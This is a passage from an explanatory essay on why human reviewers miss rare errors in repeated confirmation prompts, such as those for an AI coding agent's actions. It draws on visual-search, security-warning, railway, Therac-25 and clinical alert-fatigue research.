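People used the key almost only to correct misses. People without the key slowed down on the search after a miss, as if they had noticed it. The experiment was small, with ten people in each group and 20 rare tools per person, so it could easily have failed to detect a modest remaining effect. But it shows that most of the extra misses in this task came from answering before thinking.

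Signal detection scores would have hidden the fact that many people in the group without the correction key had the evidence but pressed the wrong key. That group gave false alarms on 0.70% of the searches without a tool when tools were common and 0.06% when they were rare. Those averages give a d' of about 3.7 in both cases, while c rises from 0.59 to 1.37. A higher c with a steady d' usually indicates that people are demanding more evidence, but pressing a practised key out of habit can produce the same scores.

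The false alarms are also evidence against random skipping. The hit rate fell by about a quarter, from 90% to 69%. If people had skipped a quarter of the searches at random, their false alarm rate should have fallen by a quarter too. That would have meant about 50 false alarms among the 9,800 searches without a tool in the rare condition, but there were only about six.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied to Fleck and Mitroff in 2009 with a harder search, for guns and knives in realistic images of baggage. People could call back a bag after answering, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Hasty answers therefore explain misses in easy searches better than misses in difficult ones. Approving a deletion you meant to reject is like a miss in an easy search, and being able to take back the answer would help if the command hadn't already run. Failing to see that a long shell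 command deletes the wrong folder is more like a miss in the baggage search.

#### A shift in the threshold

Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that false alarms fell as misses rose in a baggage search, and that sensitivity, if anything, increased. *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) lists this shift in the criterion, or threshold for reporting a target, as a possible source of the misses, along with giving up the search too early and pressing the wrong key. The 2007 team also tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly and adding a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and telling people whether each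 answer was right. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as would be expected if the bursts had moved their threshold rather than improved their sensitivity.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where targets appeared 1% to 30% of the time with searches where they appeared about half the time. With rare targets, c was higher by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.37 lower to 0.11 higher, so it may not have changed.

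The true shift in c could be smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Individual studies could also find real differences in sensitivity in either direction. Still, if rare errors usually made people worse at telling targets from non-targets, this average should have shown it.

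### A sensible threshold can miss most errors

"Only readier to approve" sounds like the milder diagnosis, but it can cost more errors than a loss of skill does. Someone who wants to give as many correct answers as possible should raise their threshold when errors are rare. Under the equal-spread assumptions of signal detection theory, the best threshold is

c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d'

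where p is again the share of actions that are wrong and ln is the natural logarithm. If both kinds of mistake cost the same and half the actions are wrong, the best c is 0. If 5% are wrong and d' is 2.12, it is ln(19)/2.12, about 1.39. This person rejects only 37% of wrong actions and 0.7% of correct ones. In 1,000 actions they give about 38 wrong answers, compared with 105 for the reviewer in the original example, whose c was 0.22. But they let through 31 wrong actions instead of 10.

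The formula also gives a lower threshold when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If it does 19 times as much harm, the best c at 5% is 0 again. A reviewer who treats a wrongly rejected test run and a wrongly approved deletion as equally bad will approve far too much, even if they read every word.

Selective friction can help here too, apart from its effect on whether people read the prompts. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 actions were wrong, and a signal picked out 100 actions that included 7 of the 10. A reviewer with a d' of 2.12 who considers wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally bad would reject about 13% of the wrong actions when reviewing all 1,000, where the error rate is 1%, and about 44% when reviewing only the 100, where it is 7%. The reviewer would catch about three of the ten errors instead of one, with no gain in skill.

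#### What people learn from being right

People have to learn that errors are rare, and they seem to learn it from feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in c was about one standard deviation larger when people were told after every search whether they had answered correctly. The confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the extra shift could be very small or very large. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

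Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, directly compared how people detect rare targets with and without feedback. The 106 people who received feedback showed the usual rise in misses when targets were rare. The 98 who received none showed no reliable rise in misses and gave more false alarms. This result comes from a conference abstract, but it fits earlier work on classification that Caruso and colleagues review. When people sort items one at a time without feedback and one category becomes rare, they start to include borderline items in it.

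So a developer whose agent rarely errs, and who never learns how its actions turned out, could in principle begin to see danger in ordinary commands. Most developers do get feedback, but it is lopsided. A passing test run confirms an approval within seconds, while the damage from a bad approval can stay hidden. This probably pushes developers towards approval more strongly than the accurate feedback in the laboratory does, although none of these experiments tested that.

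### How much is wandering attention?

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. Each of their 60 participants searched 1,420 times for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for 27 participants and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had just been thinking about the task or something else.

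When the T was rare, people missed it more often and reported more mind wandering on the searches that contained one. The statistical model that best predicted their misses used only whether their minds had been wandering, and adding the T's frequency did not improve it. But Dewis and colleagues did not rule out a separate effect of rarity, because several other models fitted almost as well and the fullest one still showed a direct effect.

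When people's minds wandered, they gave more false alarms as well as more misses, and they took slightly longer over searches without a target. They were apparently still searching, but badly, which differs from leaving prompts unread as in the mixture model. Mind wandering therefore reduces sensitivity while it lasts, and checking for fast clicks would not detect it.

This is hard to reconcile with the averages from Caruso and colleagues, in which sensitivity barely changed. One possible reason is that people reported their thoughts after answering. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback, to keep people from blaming wrong answers on mind-wandering. But Fleck and Mitroff's participants often noticed their own misses without feedback. Someone who realises they have just missed a T may well decide they must have been thinking about something else, in which case the misses would partly cause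 the reports that are supposed to explain them.

### Errors rarer than any experiment

Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used targets in 2% to 5% of searches. The most worrying errors by an AI agent, such as wiping a disk, should be much rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches from the smartphone game Airport Scanner and found that players were very bad at spotting the rarest items. The paper compares these items to a sign of breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. A reviewer who answers 100 prompts a day would see an error that rare about once every 20 working days.

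Experiments can't wait for rare errors to occur naturally, so researchers plant more of them. Fleck and Mitroff thought this might be safe, because rarity made no difference in their task once people could correct themselves. Van Wert and colleagues' baggage-search results make that doubtful for difficult judgements. If an agent is wrong 1% of the time and a study plants enough errors to raise that to 10%, participants who notice will become readier to report errors. They will then catch a larger share of the planted errors than they would have caught of the agent's own.

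## What do experiments on computer security warnings show?

A security warning interrupts someone who is trying to open a website or install an app and asks whether they want to continue, so it resembles a confirmation prompt more closely than a baggage search does. Researchers blamed habituation for ignored warnings long before they measured it. In one experiment that Vance and colleagues review, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those later said they had done so because they saw warnings every day. In another, people responded poorly to every browser warning the researchers tried. The researchers attributed this to habituation too, although warnings that nobody understood would have produced the same result.

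### The brain's response to a repeated warning

A group based largely at Brigham Young University tried to observe habituation directly using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen to show which parts of the brain are active. They looked for repetition suppression, a weaker brain response to something the person has already seen. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further exposures.

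Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, measured how brain activity changed as people saw the same images repeatedly. Twenty-two people lay in a scanner and looked at 20 security warnings and 20 pictures of ordinary software, six times each in random order. Each image stayed up for three seconds, and people pressed a button to say whether it was common or uncommon in their experience. Activity changed with repetition in 15 brain regions, and in 13 of them it kept falling through all six showings.

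Activity rose in the other two regions. Both belong to the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people engage less with a task. Kirwan and colleagues suggest that people's minds wandered more as the pictures repeated, though they didn't ask people what they were thinking about. This explanation would fit the search experiment by Dewis and colleagues.

To check for fatigue, the researchers scattered another 20 software pictures through the session and showed each only once. Tired people should have responded weakly to these too. In nearly every brain region, the new pictures produced more activity than the last showing of the repeated ones. The exception was the response to warnings in the right anterior insula, a region that other studies link to anxiety and the anticipation of bad events.

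Warnings produced more activity than ordinary software in that region, but repetition reduced the response to both by a similar amount. In 2014, Anderson, Vance and colleagues reported more severe habituation to warnings than to ordinary software. But Kirwan and colleagues found that in parts of the visual system, the response to software pictures fell faster than the response to warnings. The scans therefore don't settle whether alarming content slows habituation.

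A weaker brain response to a repeated warning also doesn't mean that the person missed it. Neuroscientists still disagree about what causes this weakening, known as repetition suppression. Nerve cells that have just responded may need time before they can respond fully again, or the brain may respond less to whatever it expects. Either could happen in a person who knows what the warning says. Similarly, a shorter reading time doesn't mean that the person missed the warning. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* (Zaaba, Lim and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures, but someone who has just read a message doesn't need another 15 seconds to read it again.

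Vance, Kirwan and colleagues conclude in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (2017) that the root cause of habituation is "an obligatory neurobiological response, rather than willful carelessness". The brain scans are good evidence that the response to repeated warnings falls without people deciding to ignore them. They are much weaker evidence about why people click through real warnings, because participants in the scanner had no website to reach or computer to protect.

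### Five days in the scanner

A single session can't show whether people recover from one day to the next. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) reports an experiment in which 15 people were scanned at the same time each day for five consecutive days while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

Each person saw 40 warnings, each shown four times a day. Half were static, meaning that they always looked the same. The other half were polymorphic, meaning that their appearance changed each time. Each day, a polymorphic warning appeared once with an added symbol, once with a red background, once with a jiggle and once zooming in. The researchers picked these four changes because they had held attention best out of 12 in earlier work. Each session had 260 pictures, made up of the warnings and pictures of ordinary software. Twenty of the software pictures were new each day, as a check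 for fatigue. People rated the severity of what they saw on a four-point scale.

The eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. People averaged 9.1 fixations per picture on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a 19% drop, although every picture stayed on screen for three seconds.

Within a day, people made about a quarter of a fixation fewer each time a warning was repeated, or about 0.76 fewer on the fourth showing than on the first. By the next day they had regained 0.37 on average, about half of the decline, and the unrecovered half accumulated over the week. The features of habituation described earlier predict that recovery should shrink with each round. The eye tracking suggested that it did, but the brain scans showed no reliable trend.

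Polymorphic warnings held attention better than static ones, though the advantage in the eye-tracking data is smaller than the paper's word "substantially" suggests. Fixations on polymorphic warnings fell about two-thirds as fast within a day and about four-fifths as fast across the week. A day's break restored no more attention to the polymorphic warnings than to the static ones.

Fifteen people is also a small sample for comparing two designs. The researchers justified it with a pilot study, from which they calculated that four people would be enough to detect the effect of repetition. That calculation does not show how many people they needed to detect a difference between two kinds of warning.

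### Three weeks of app warnings

The second experiment in the paper matters more for confirmation prompts, because people had to make decisions and some of those decisions were wrong.

The researchers built a web-based store for Android apps and told students that it belonged to someone else. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to pick three of ten unfamiliar apps, install them on their own phones and rank them. When they clicked "Download", a warning listed the permissions that the app wanted. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper. The instructions told students not to install any app that asked to charge purchases to a credit card, delete photos, record audio at any time or sell browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four permissions before they started.

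Of 134 students who began, 32 dropped out within the first seven days. The other 102 saw 7,248 warnings, an average of 4.74 per person per weekday. In 2,695 of the warnings, or 37%, the app requested a forbidden permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students. The other 47 got a polymorphic warning with 16 variations, half of them animated. The store showed each student four of the variations at random and switched to another four every four days.

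| | Static warning | Polymorphic warning |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 55 | 47 |
| Risky apps rejected at the start | 87% | 87% |
| Risky apps rejected after three weeks | 55% | 76% |

The decline was gradual. In the study's statistical model, each additional warning multiplied the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 0.973 in the static group and 0.988 in the polymorphic group. These small reductions compound over the 71 warnings that the average student saw. Leaving aside the effect of breaks, that many static warnings would reduce the odds in favour of rejecting a risky app from about 8 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1.

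Breaks helped here too, with the odds of rejecting a risky app about 2.2 times as high after a day or more without warnings. This result is shakier than the others because it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one direction. Breaks helped both groups about equally.

#### Why did the students install risky apps?

Besides habituation, students may also have learned that heeding the warnings wasn't worth the effort. When they installed a risky app, nothing bad happened to their photos and nobody charged their credit cards. The instructions vaguely threatened that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps, but rejecting an app meant going back to find another one.

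Vance and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call the "crying wolf" effect, but reply that the polymorphic group had the same experience and kept rejecting most risky apps. This reply is good but limited. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so the 21-point gap at the end most likely came from the changing appearance. Neither fatigue nor a deliberate judgment that checking isn't worth the time would be expected to produce such a gap.

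But the polymorphic group also declined, by 11 points, and the static group could have lost at least as much for reasons unrelated to the warning's appearance. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 11-point decline came from learning that the apps were harmless and how much came from habituation that the changing design failed to prevent. Every student in the polymorphic group also reported noticing the changes, so some may have guessed that the study was about warnings and adjusted their behavior.

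#### A hit rate without a false-alarm rate

In signal detection theory, 87% and 55% are hit rates. The paper doesn't report how often students rejected the safe apps, which would give the false-alarm rate, so readers can't calculate d' or c.

The missing number makes a big difference. Suppose the static group began by rejecting 5% of safe apps. If they were still rejecting 5% after three weeks, their d' fell from 2.77 to 1.77, and they had become much worse at telling risky apps from safe ones. If they ended up rejecting only 0.4%, their d' hadn't changed and they had only become more willing to install apps. If they had started skipping 37% of the warnings at random but judged the rest as carefully as before, they would have rejected about 3% of safe apps and had a d' of about 1.98.

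The benefit of the polymorphic warning is ambiguous in the same way. A red box that jiggles could make people read more carefully or make them suspicious of everything. If the static group ended with a d' of 1.77, the polymorphic group could have reached a 76% hit rate with the same d' by rejecting 14% of safe apps. In a tool that people use all day, that many needless rejections would be a serious problem.

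Other polymorphic designs have had similar success, with similar gaps in the evidence. Vance and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which randomly moving the answer buttons made people ignore warnings less often in risky situations. Zaaba and colleagues describe another with 30 participants, most of whom spent longer on a changing warning than on a standard one. They interpret this as less habituation, but the extra time could also be because people need longer to find their way around any unfamiliar box.

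### Habituation to one box affects another

People see far more notifications than security warnings, and software companies encourage designers to make them all look alike. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested whether habituation to a harmless notification carries over to a security warning that the person has never seen. This carry-over is generalisation, a feature of habituation described earlier.

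In one experiment, researchers recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to sort pictures of Batman into animated and photographed ones. People had ten seconds for each picture. After each one, a box showed their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. For 480 participants, a security warning appeared without notice in place of one score box, and the task ended once they had answered it. Some got the warning after their first picture, before they had seen any score boxes, and others after their fifteenth, when they had clicked through 14.

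The participants used their own computers and were told that the task would load outside websites at their own risk. Many seem to have believed it. One wrote afterwards that the warning had made them "pause for a second and panic".

Each of the 480 participants saw one of four warnings. A request to share their location looked most like the score box, and a request to install a browser add-on was the next most similar. The other two, a message about saving a program file and one about opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs inside the file), looked quite different from it. The percentages below are calculated from the odds in the paper, and each is based on about 60 people.

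| Warning | Resemblance to the score box | Accepted when shown first | Accepted after 14 score boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Install add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Open macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |
| Save program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |

The increase for the location request is fairly convincing, but the increase for the add-on request is not, because it passes only a one-sided test and its 95% confidence interval includes the possibility of no effect. People also moved the mouse about 37% faster over the warnings after 14 score boxes, which the researchers treat as a sign of reduced attention. Among people who saw a message late, those shown the add-on request were far more likely to say afterwards that they hadn't noticed it than those shown either of the two dissimilar messages.

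To rule out fatigue, the researchers showed the other 120 people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, again after either the first or the fifteenth picture. If clicking through 14 boxes had tired people, those who saw the duck late should have reacted differently from those who saw it early. Neither mouse speed nor response time differed reliably between them. This is the test for stimulus specificity, and it works well here, although a task of about five minutes was unlikely to tire anyone much.

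Learning is a more serious alternative explanation. Vance and colleagues concede that people might have answered faster because they had learned where to click and when. The duck picture can't rule this out, because habituation and a practised click could both carry over to similar boxes without affecting how people respond to the duck.

The experiment also doesn't isolate appearance as the reason only some warnings became less effective, because the four warnings asked for different things and people accepted them at very different rates from the start. A cleaner test would keep the text the same and change only the appearance. The response times don't fit the pattern perfectly either. People answered the save-file message faster after 14 score boxes (p = 0.021), even though it looked nothing like them, and the paper counts this as no difference.

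Even with these doubts, the result is a reason to worry about coding agents that use the same confirmation box for everything, because fourteen harmless clicks raised acceptance of an unfamiliar request from about a quarter to nearly half.

### Many browser users heed warnings

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt found that many people pay attention to warnings on their own computers, although the experiments so far suggest that hardly anyone would. They used data that Chrome and Firefox collected from real users, covering more than 25 million warning displays. Threatpost dates the data to May and June 2013.

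Users continued past about 10% of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about 25% of Chrome's. They more often continued past warnings about SSL, the protocol that secures connections to websites. Firefox users continued past a third of these warnings and Chrome users past 70.2%, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013).

These figures are consistent with the app store experiment. Firefox users heeded about 90% of malware and phishing warnings, close to the 87% of risky apps that students rejected at the start. The percentages are averages over all displays, so they can't show whether individual users became less careful over time. They do show that a warning can work well in ordinary use, but they vary widely, and that variation needs explaining.

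#### How often the warnings appear

A participant in the five-day experiment saw warnings 160 times in under half an hour. Most people see real security warnings only occasionally, so they have less opportunity to habituate and more time to recover.

One finding in the browser data suggests that frequency matters. Vance and colleagues report that Akhawe and Felt found users were least likely to heed the most common SSL error and also responded to it fastest, which Akhawe and Felt considered "indicative of warning fatigue". According to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*, they advised designers to limit how many warnings people see. But the most common error may also be the one that is most often harmless, and people could be ignoring it because they have learned this. If so, improving the warnings would help more than reducing their number.

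#### What the warnings look like

Bitdefender's *Users more aware of browser security warnings study finds* attributes users' greater awareness to better design. Browser makers had replaced toolbar phishing alerts with full-page warnings. Malkin and Egelman (2018) likewise write in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* that recent design improvements had made people heed warnings more often, though still not as often as they could.

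A better design can help the first time someone sees it, so we can learn little about habituation from these gains. They are still a reason not to blame habituation for every ignored warning. Chrome users continued past SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Differences in design, in the people who chose each browser or in the number of false warnings could all have contributed.

#### How often the warnings are false

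WeLiveSecurity quotes two explanations that the researchers gave for Chrome's 70.2% clickthrough rate: either users were ignoring valid warnings, or invalid warnings were annoying them. Clicking through would be a mistake in the first case but reasonable in the second. An SSL warning can appear because an attacker is intercepting the connection or because the owner of a harmless site set it up incorrectly. If only one SSL warning in 1,000 came from an attack, a person who obeyed them all would give up 999 harmless visits to avoid that attack, and ignoring a warning would usually be the right decision.

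Malkin and Egelman surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they encountered a real warning. Zaaba and colleagues, who appear to describe the same survey, report that the site's reputation was a vital factor in most users' decisions and that people felt confident they understood the warning. A person who continues to a site they trust may have read the warning and decided, perhaps wrongly, that it was mistaken, rather than ignored it out of habit.

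Counting displays instead of people can also let a few users who see many warnings skew the result. Suppose 90 people each see one SSL warning and turn back, while 10 people each see 21, perhaps because their employer's website is badly set up, and continue every time. Users have then continued past 210 of 300 warnings, or 70%, although 90 of the 100 people heeded the only warning they saw.

### From warnings to confirmation prompts

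Most of this research measures whether people look at a warning or obey it. A reviewer of an agent's actions has the harder task of approving the correct actions and rejecting the wrong ones.

The imaging experiments least resemble the task of checking confirmation prompts, because the repeated pictures were identical or changed only in appearance, so looking less closely could not make anyone miss an error. In a confirmation prompt it can, because the command changes while the box around it stays the same. Two online experiments that Vance and colleagues review are more similar to this task. In one, a dialog appeared many times in quick succession before its content changed, and only 14% of people noticed the change immediately. In the other, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third of what it had been. But people in these two experiments saw far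 more dialogs in a short time than they normally would.

The app store experiment is the best match because the students had to find a forbidden item in a list that changed from app to app, inside a box that always looked the same, and there was a right answer. They missed risky apps more often as the experiment went on, even though 37% of the warnings they saw contained something forbidden, so rarity can't explain the decline. A developer whose agent gets 1% of its actions wrong would face both repetition and rare errors, and no experiment on warnings shows how the two effects combine.

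A developer in Manual mode could also see 71 prompts in an afternoon, while the average student took three weeks to see that many warnings. This leaves less time for attention to recover, so it could fall faster within the day than it did in the app store. It is uncertain whether attention would also stay lower for longer, because in the startle experiments long intervals led to the more lasting decline.

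The students had a large advantage over the developer because they knew exactly which four permissions to reject. Anyone who read the words "Delete your photos" could recognise one of them. The experiment therefore tested whether people kept reading rather than how well they could judge a request.

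## What do hospitals, railways and control rooms show?

The students in the app store experiment answered warnings for three weeks and risked little more than their photos and some course credit. Train drivers, doctors and air traffic controllers answer alerts for years, and people can die if they ignore the wrong one. Researchers mostly have to study these workers through records kept for other purposes, which makes it harder to tell why their response to alerts declined.

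### The button in the driver's cab

British railways have long used the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which works much like a confirmation prompt. As a train approaches a signal, a magnet between the rails sets off a sound in the cab. A green signal produces a bell or chime. A yellow or red signal produces a horn, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. Pressing the button leaves the driver in control and turns a disc on the desk, called the sunflower, yellow and black as a reminder.

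Doing nothing is the safe option with both the railway's Automatic Warning System (AWS) and a confirmation prompt, because the train stops or the command doesn't run. One press removes that protection. Britain's Health and Safety Executive noted in an inquiry report that AWS no longer monitors drivers' actions once they have responded. Pressing the button shows that someone in the cab is awake, but not that they looked at the signal.

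Nobody had ever thought a train driver would ignore the AWS warning, according to a railwayman turned author quoted in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS* (McLeod, Walker and Mills), but drivers did. *Analysing and modelling train driver performance* (McLeod, Walker and colleagues) describes the 1989 Purley crash, in which the driver must have cancelled two warnings on the way to a red signal and was then "completely at a loss" to understand what had happened.

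#### How drivers use it

McLeod and colleagues surveyed 277 drivers, and 155 (56%) said they had at some point cancelled a warning "automatically". Most of those said it had happened one to six times, and very few said it happened daily. The true numbers could be higher, since people are unlikely to remember everything they do without thinking.

The researchers also had a small sample of on-train recorder data, covering 11 horn warnings. In seven cases the driver was already pressing the button when the horn sounded, apparently because they had seen the magnet on the track ahead. In the other four, the driver pressed it an average of 0.6 seconds after the horn.

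These fast presses look like the automatic responding described earlier, but they don't prove that the driver missed the signal. Drivers can often see a signal several seconds before they reach it, so they may have read it already. The driver sped up after five of the 11 warnings, but McLeod and colleagues consider most of this acceleration legitimate. The recordings covered only one driver on one route on one day.

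Other evidence suggests that drivers still notice the horn itself, and so are not fully habituated to it. McLeod and colleagues report an eye-movement study in which, at a significant proportion of signals, drivers were looking elsewhere until the sound of AWS drew their attention.

McLeod and colleagues attribute many of the failures to mode errors rather than habituation. The same horn can sound for a yellow signal, a red signal, a speed restriction or some level crossings, and the sunflower doesn't show which. A driver who hears the horn and presses the button but mistakes a signal warning for a speed restriction warning has made a mode error. In British incident data from 1996 to 2002, the most common reason for passing a red signal was failing to respond to an earlier cautionary one, and McLeod and colleagues interpret these cases as mode errors. If they are right, a driver could pay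 close attention to every horn and still make the mistake.

#### What accident inquiries found

On 24 May 2023, a driver in Brisbane with about 25 years of experience passed a red signal. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reconstructed the trip from the train's recorder in *Signal passed at danger involving passenger train TE43* (2025). Over the previous five stations, the driver had acknowledged 20 warnings for signals that were not green. The next warning was for a red signal. The driver pressed the button to acknowledge it and braked three seconds after the buzzer, but later could not remember pressing the button. The train stopped 64 metres past the signal and 296 metres behind another train.

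The driver had also just had a sneezing fit, and tested positive for COVID-19 about 12 hours later. The ATSB concluded that the earlier warnings, possibly together with the sneezing, had likely influenced the driver's response. This judgment about one event is plausible, but nobody can tell from the recorder how the driver would have reacted without those 20 warnings.

A train travelling at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in three seconds. Braking the moment the buzzer sounded would have shortened the overrun to roughly 20 metres but not prevented it. The operator's rules required drivers to slow to 20 km/h before reaching that magnet, so the mistake began earlier, when the driver left the previous station under a yellow signal and accelerated to 50 km/h. The rules also told drivers to say aloud what each restrictive signal showed and what they would do next. The operator's investigation found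 that the driver had not done this on the approach to the red signal.

The same operator had investigated a similar case in 2018 and concluded that the driver had probably "unconsciously acknowledged" the warning. According to the ATSB's *Design of the automatic warning system (AWS)*, the operator had already started work, after an incident in 2017, on making the sound quieter for green signals and louder for all others. The ATSB doubted that this would help much, because red still sounded the same as yellow. The train in the 2023 incident already had the louder buzzer.

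British inquiries also tend to find several causes. After a train passed a red signal near Didcot in 2007, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2008) found that the driver had probably cancelled two warnings in quick succession without checking the signal. It also cited his expectation that the signal would clear and his loss of focus on driving. In RAIB's *Collision between two freight trains at Loversall Carr Junction, Doncaster* (2023), the probable cause was fatigue. The driver was on a fifth consecutive shift and had an undiagnosed sleep condition, and the equipment on the track and the train did not compensate for the driver's loss of awareness.

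Inquiries also start from failures. Monk's *Silent strain, visible risk* reports that about 300 trains a year pass stop signals without authority on Britain's main lines. But nobody writes a report when a horn makes a distracted driver look up and brake. The inquiries therefore show that a driver can acknowledge a warning without acting on it, but not how often this happens.

Britain eventually added a system that depends less on the driver's attention. RAIB explains that the Train Protection and Warning System, at signals fitted with it, brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. The signal that the Doncaster driver passed was not fitted with it. Hansard (2002) records an industry estimate that the system would remove over 80% of the risk that full automatic train protection could prevent.

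### One key to proceed

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known cases between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

When the machine detected a problem, it either suspended the treatment, which required a complete reset, or paused it. According to the same article's section *The Operator Interface*, an operator could end a pause by pressing "P" for "proceed", up to five times before the machine forced a reset. The screen often showed only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not explain the numbers.

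One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to these messages. They were common, and most had nothing to do with patient safety. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

People often cite her testimony as an example of alert fatigue, and repetition may well have contributed. Her instructors had also told her that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that she believed an overdose was virtually impossible. Given that belief, pressing "P" was reasonable even for someone fully alert. Reading every message carefully might not have helped either, because the number did not indicate whether the patient was in danger, and the program did not indicate when radiation exceeded what the machine's sensors could measure. Showing the same message less often would not have given her either piece of information.

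The manufacturer had also weakened an earlier check. Operators set some values by hand in the treatment room and then typed the prescription at the console, and the computer compared the two. Operators complained that typing took too long, so before installing the first machine, the manufacturer let them copy the treatment data by pressing the return key instead. They could now press return repeatedly without looking at the numbers, and so lost the chance to notice an error while retyping them. Leveson and Turner write that this change figured in several of the accidents.

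### Overrides in hospitals

Electronic health records show alerts when a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, or when a patient is due for a test. The doctor can accept the alert or override it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review that found clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

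Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Suppose an alert warns that two drugs interact, but the patient has taken both for three years and has regular blood tests to check for problems. The doctor should override it. Many alerts are similarly irrelevant because the software lacks information the doctor has. We therefore can't infer from the override rate how many harmful orders got through. The approval rate for an AI agent's actions has the same limitation.

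An override rate can fall without any change in behaviour. Ancker and colleagues describe a hospital that removed irrelevant alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The same drop would occur if pharmacists originally saw 100 alerts and overrode 93, and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode. They would override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, while treating each of those alerts as they had before.

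A better measure is whether experts judge each override to be appropriate. In one such study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts shown at the same time. This suggests that the cause was clutter on the screen rather than repetition over months.

Doctors can also ignore alerts without feeling fatigued by them. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some doctors said they felt less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

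#### The same alert for 36 weeks

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 physicians whose software alerted them when a patient might be eligible for a clinical trial. According to Health Data Management's *Study*, the physicians responded to about half of the alerts at first, and the rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks, to 35% by week 36. The share of alerts that led to a referral fell more, from about 33% to 9%.

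The share of responses that ended in a referral fell from roughly two in three at the start to about one in four at the end. The physicians kept answering, but they increasingly answered "no". They may have stopped considering each patient properly, or they may have already referred the suitable patients or learned which ones the trial would turn away.

Habituation alone is an unconvincing explanation for the decline because the alerts were rare enough for a habituated response to recover between them. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports 907 alerts over 36 weeks, which is about five per physician, or one every seven weeks. The physicians were seeing many other alerts, though, and habituation to those could have spread to this one. Comparing them with the physicians randomly assigned to receive no alerts doesn't help explain the decline, because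 that group had none to respond to.

#### Repetition or overload?

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. The first, which they call cognitive overload, is that clinicians have too much to sort through and too few of the alerts are informative. The second, desensitisation, is that the same alert loses its effect with repeated exposure, which is close to habituation.

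The study used records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year about things like vaccines and screening, and accepted 19% of them. The same clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts a year, but fewer than 1% of these changed anything, so most of the useful evidence comes from the reminders.

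| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Repeats make up 5 percentage points more of the reminders | 10% lower |
| 100 more visits per year | No reliable difference |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher |

The first two rows support the overload theory, and the third suggests that seeing more patients was not the problem. The last row fits the theory poorly, because more drug alerts should also add to the overload. Ancker and colleagues suggest that something they did not measure, such as how many drugs the patients took, might explain it. Unmeasured differences could also explain the other rows, because the study compared clinicians who may have differed in many other ways.

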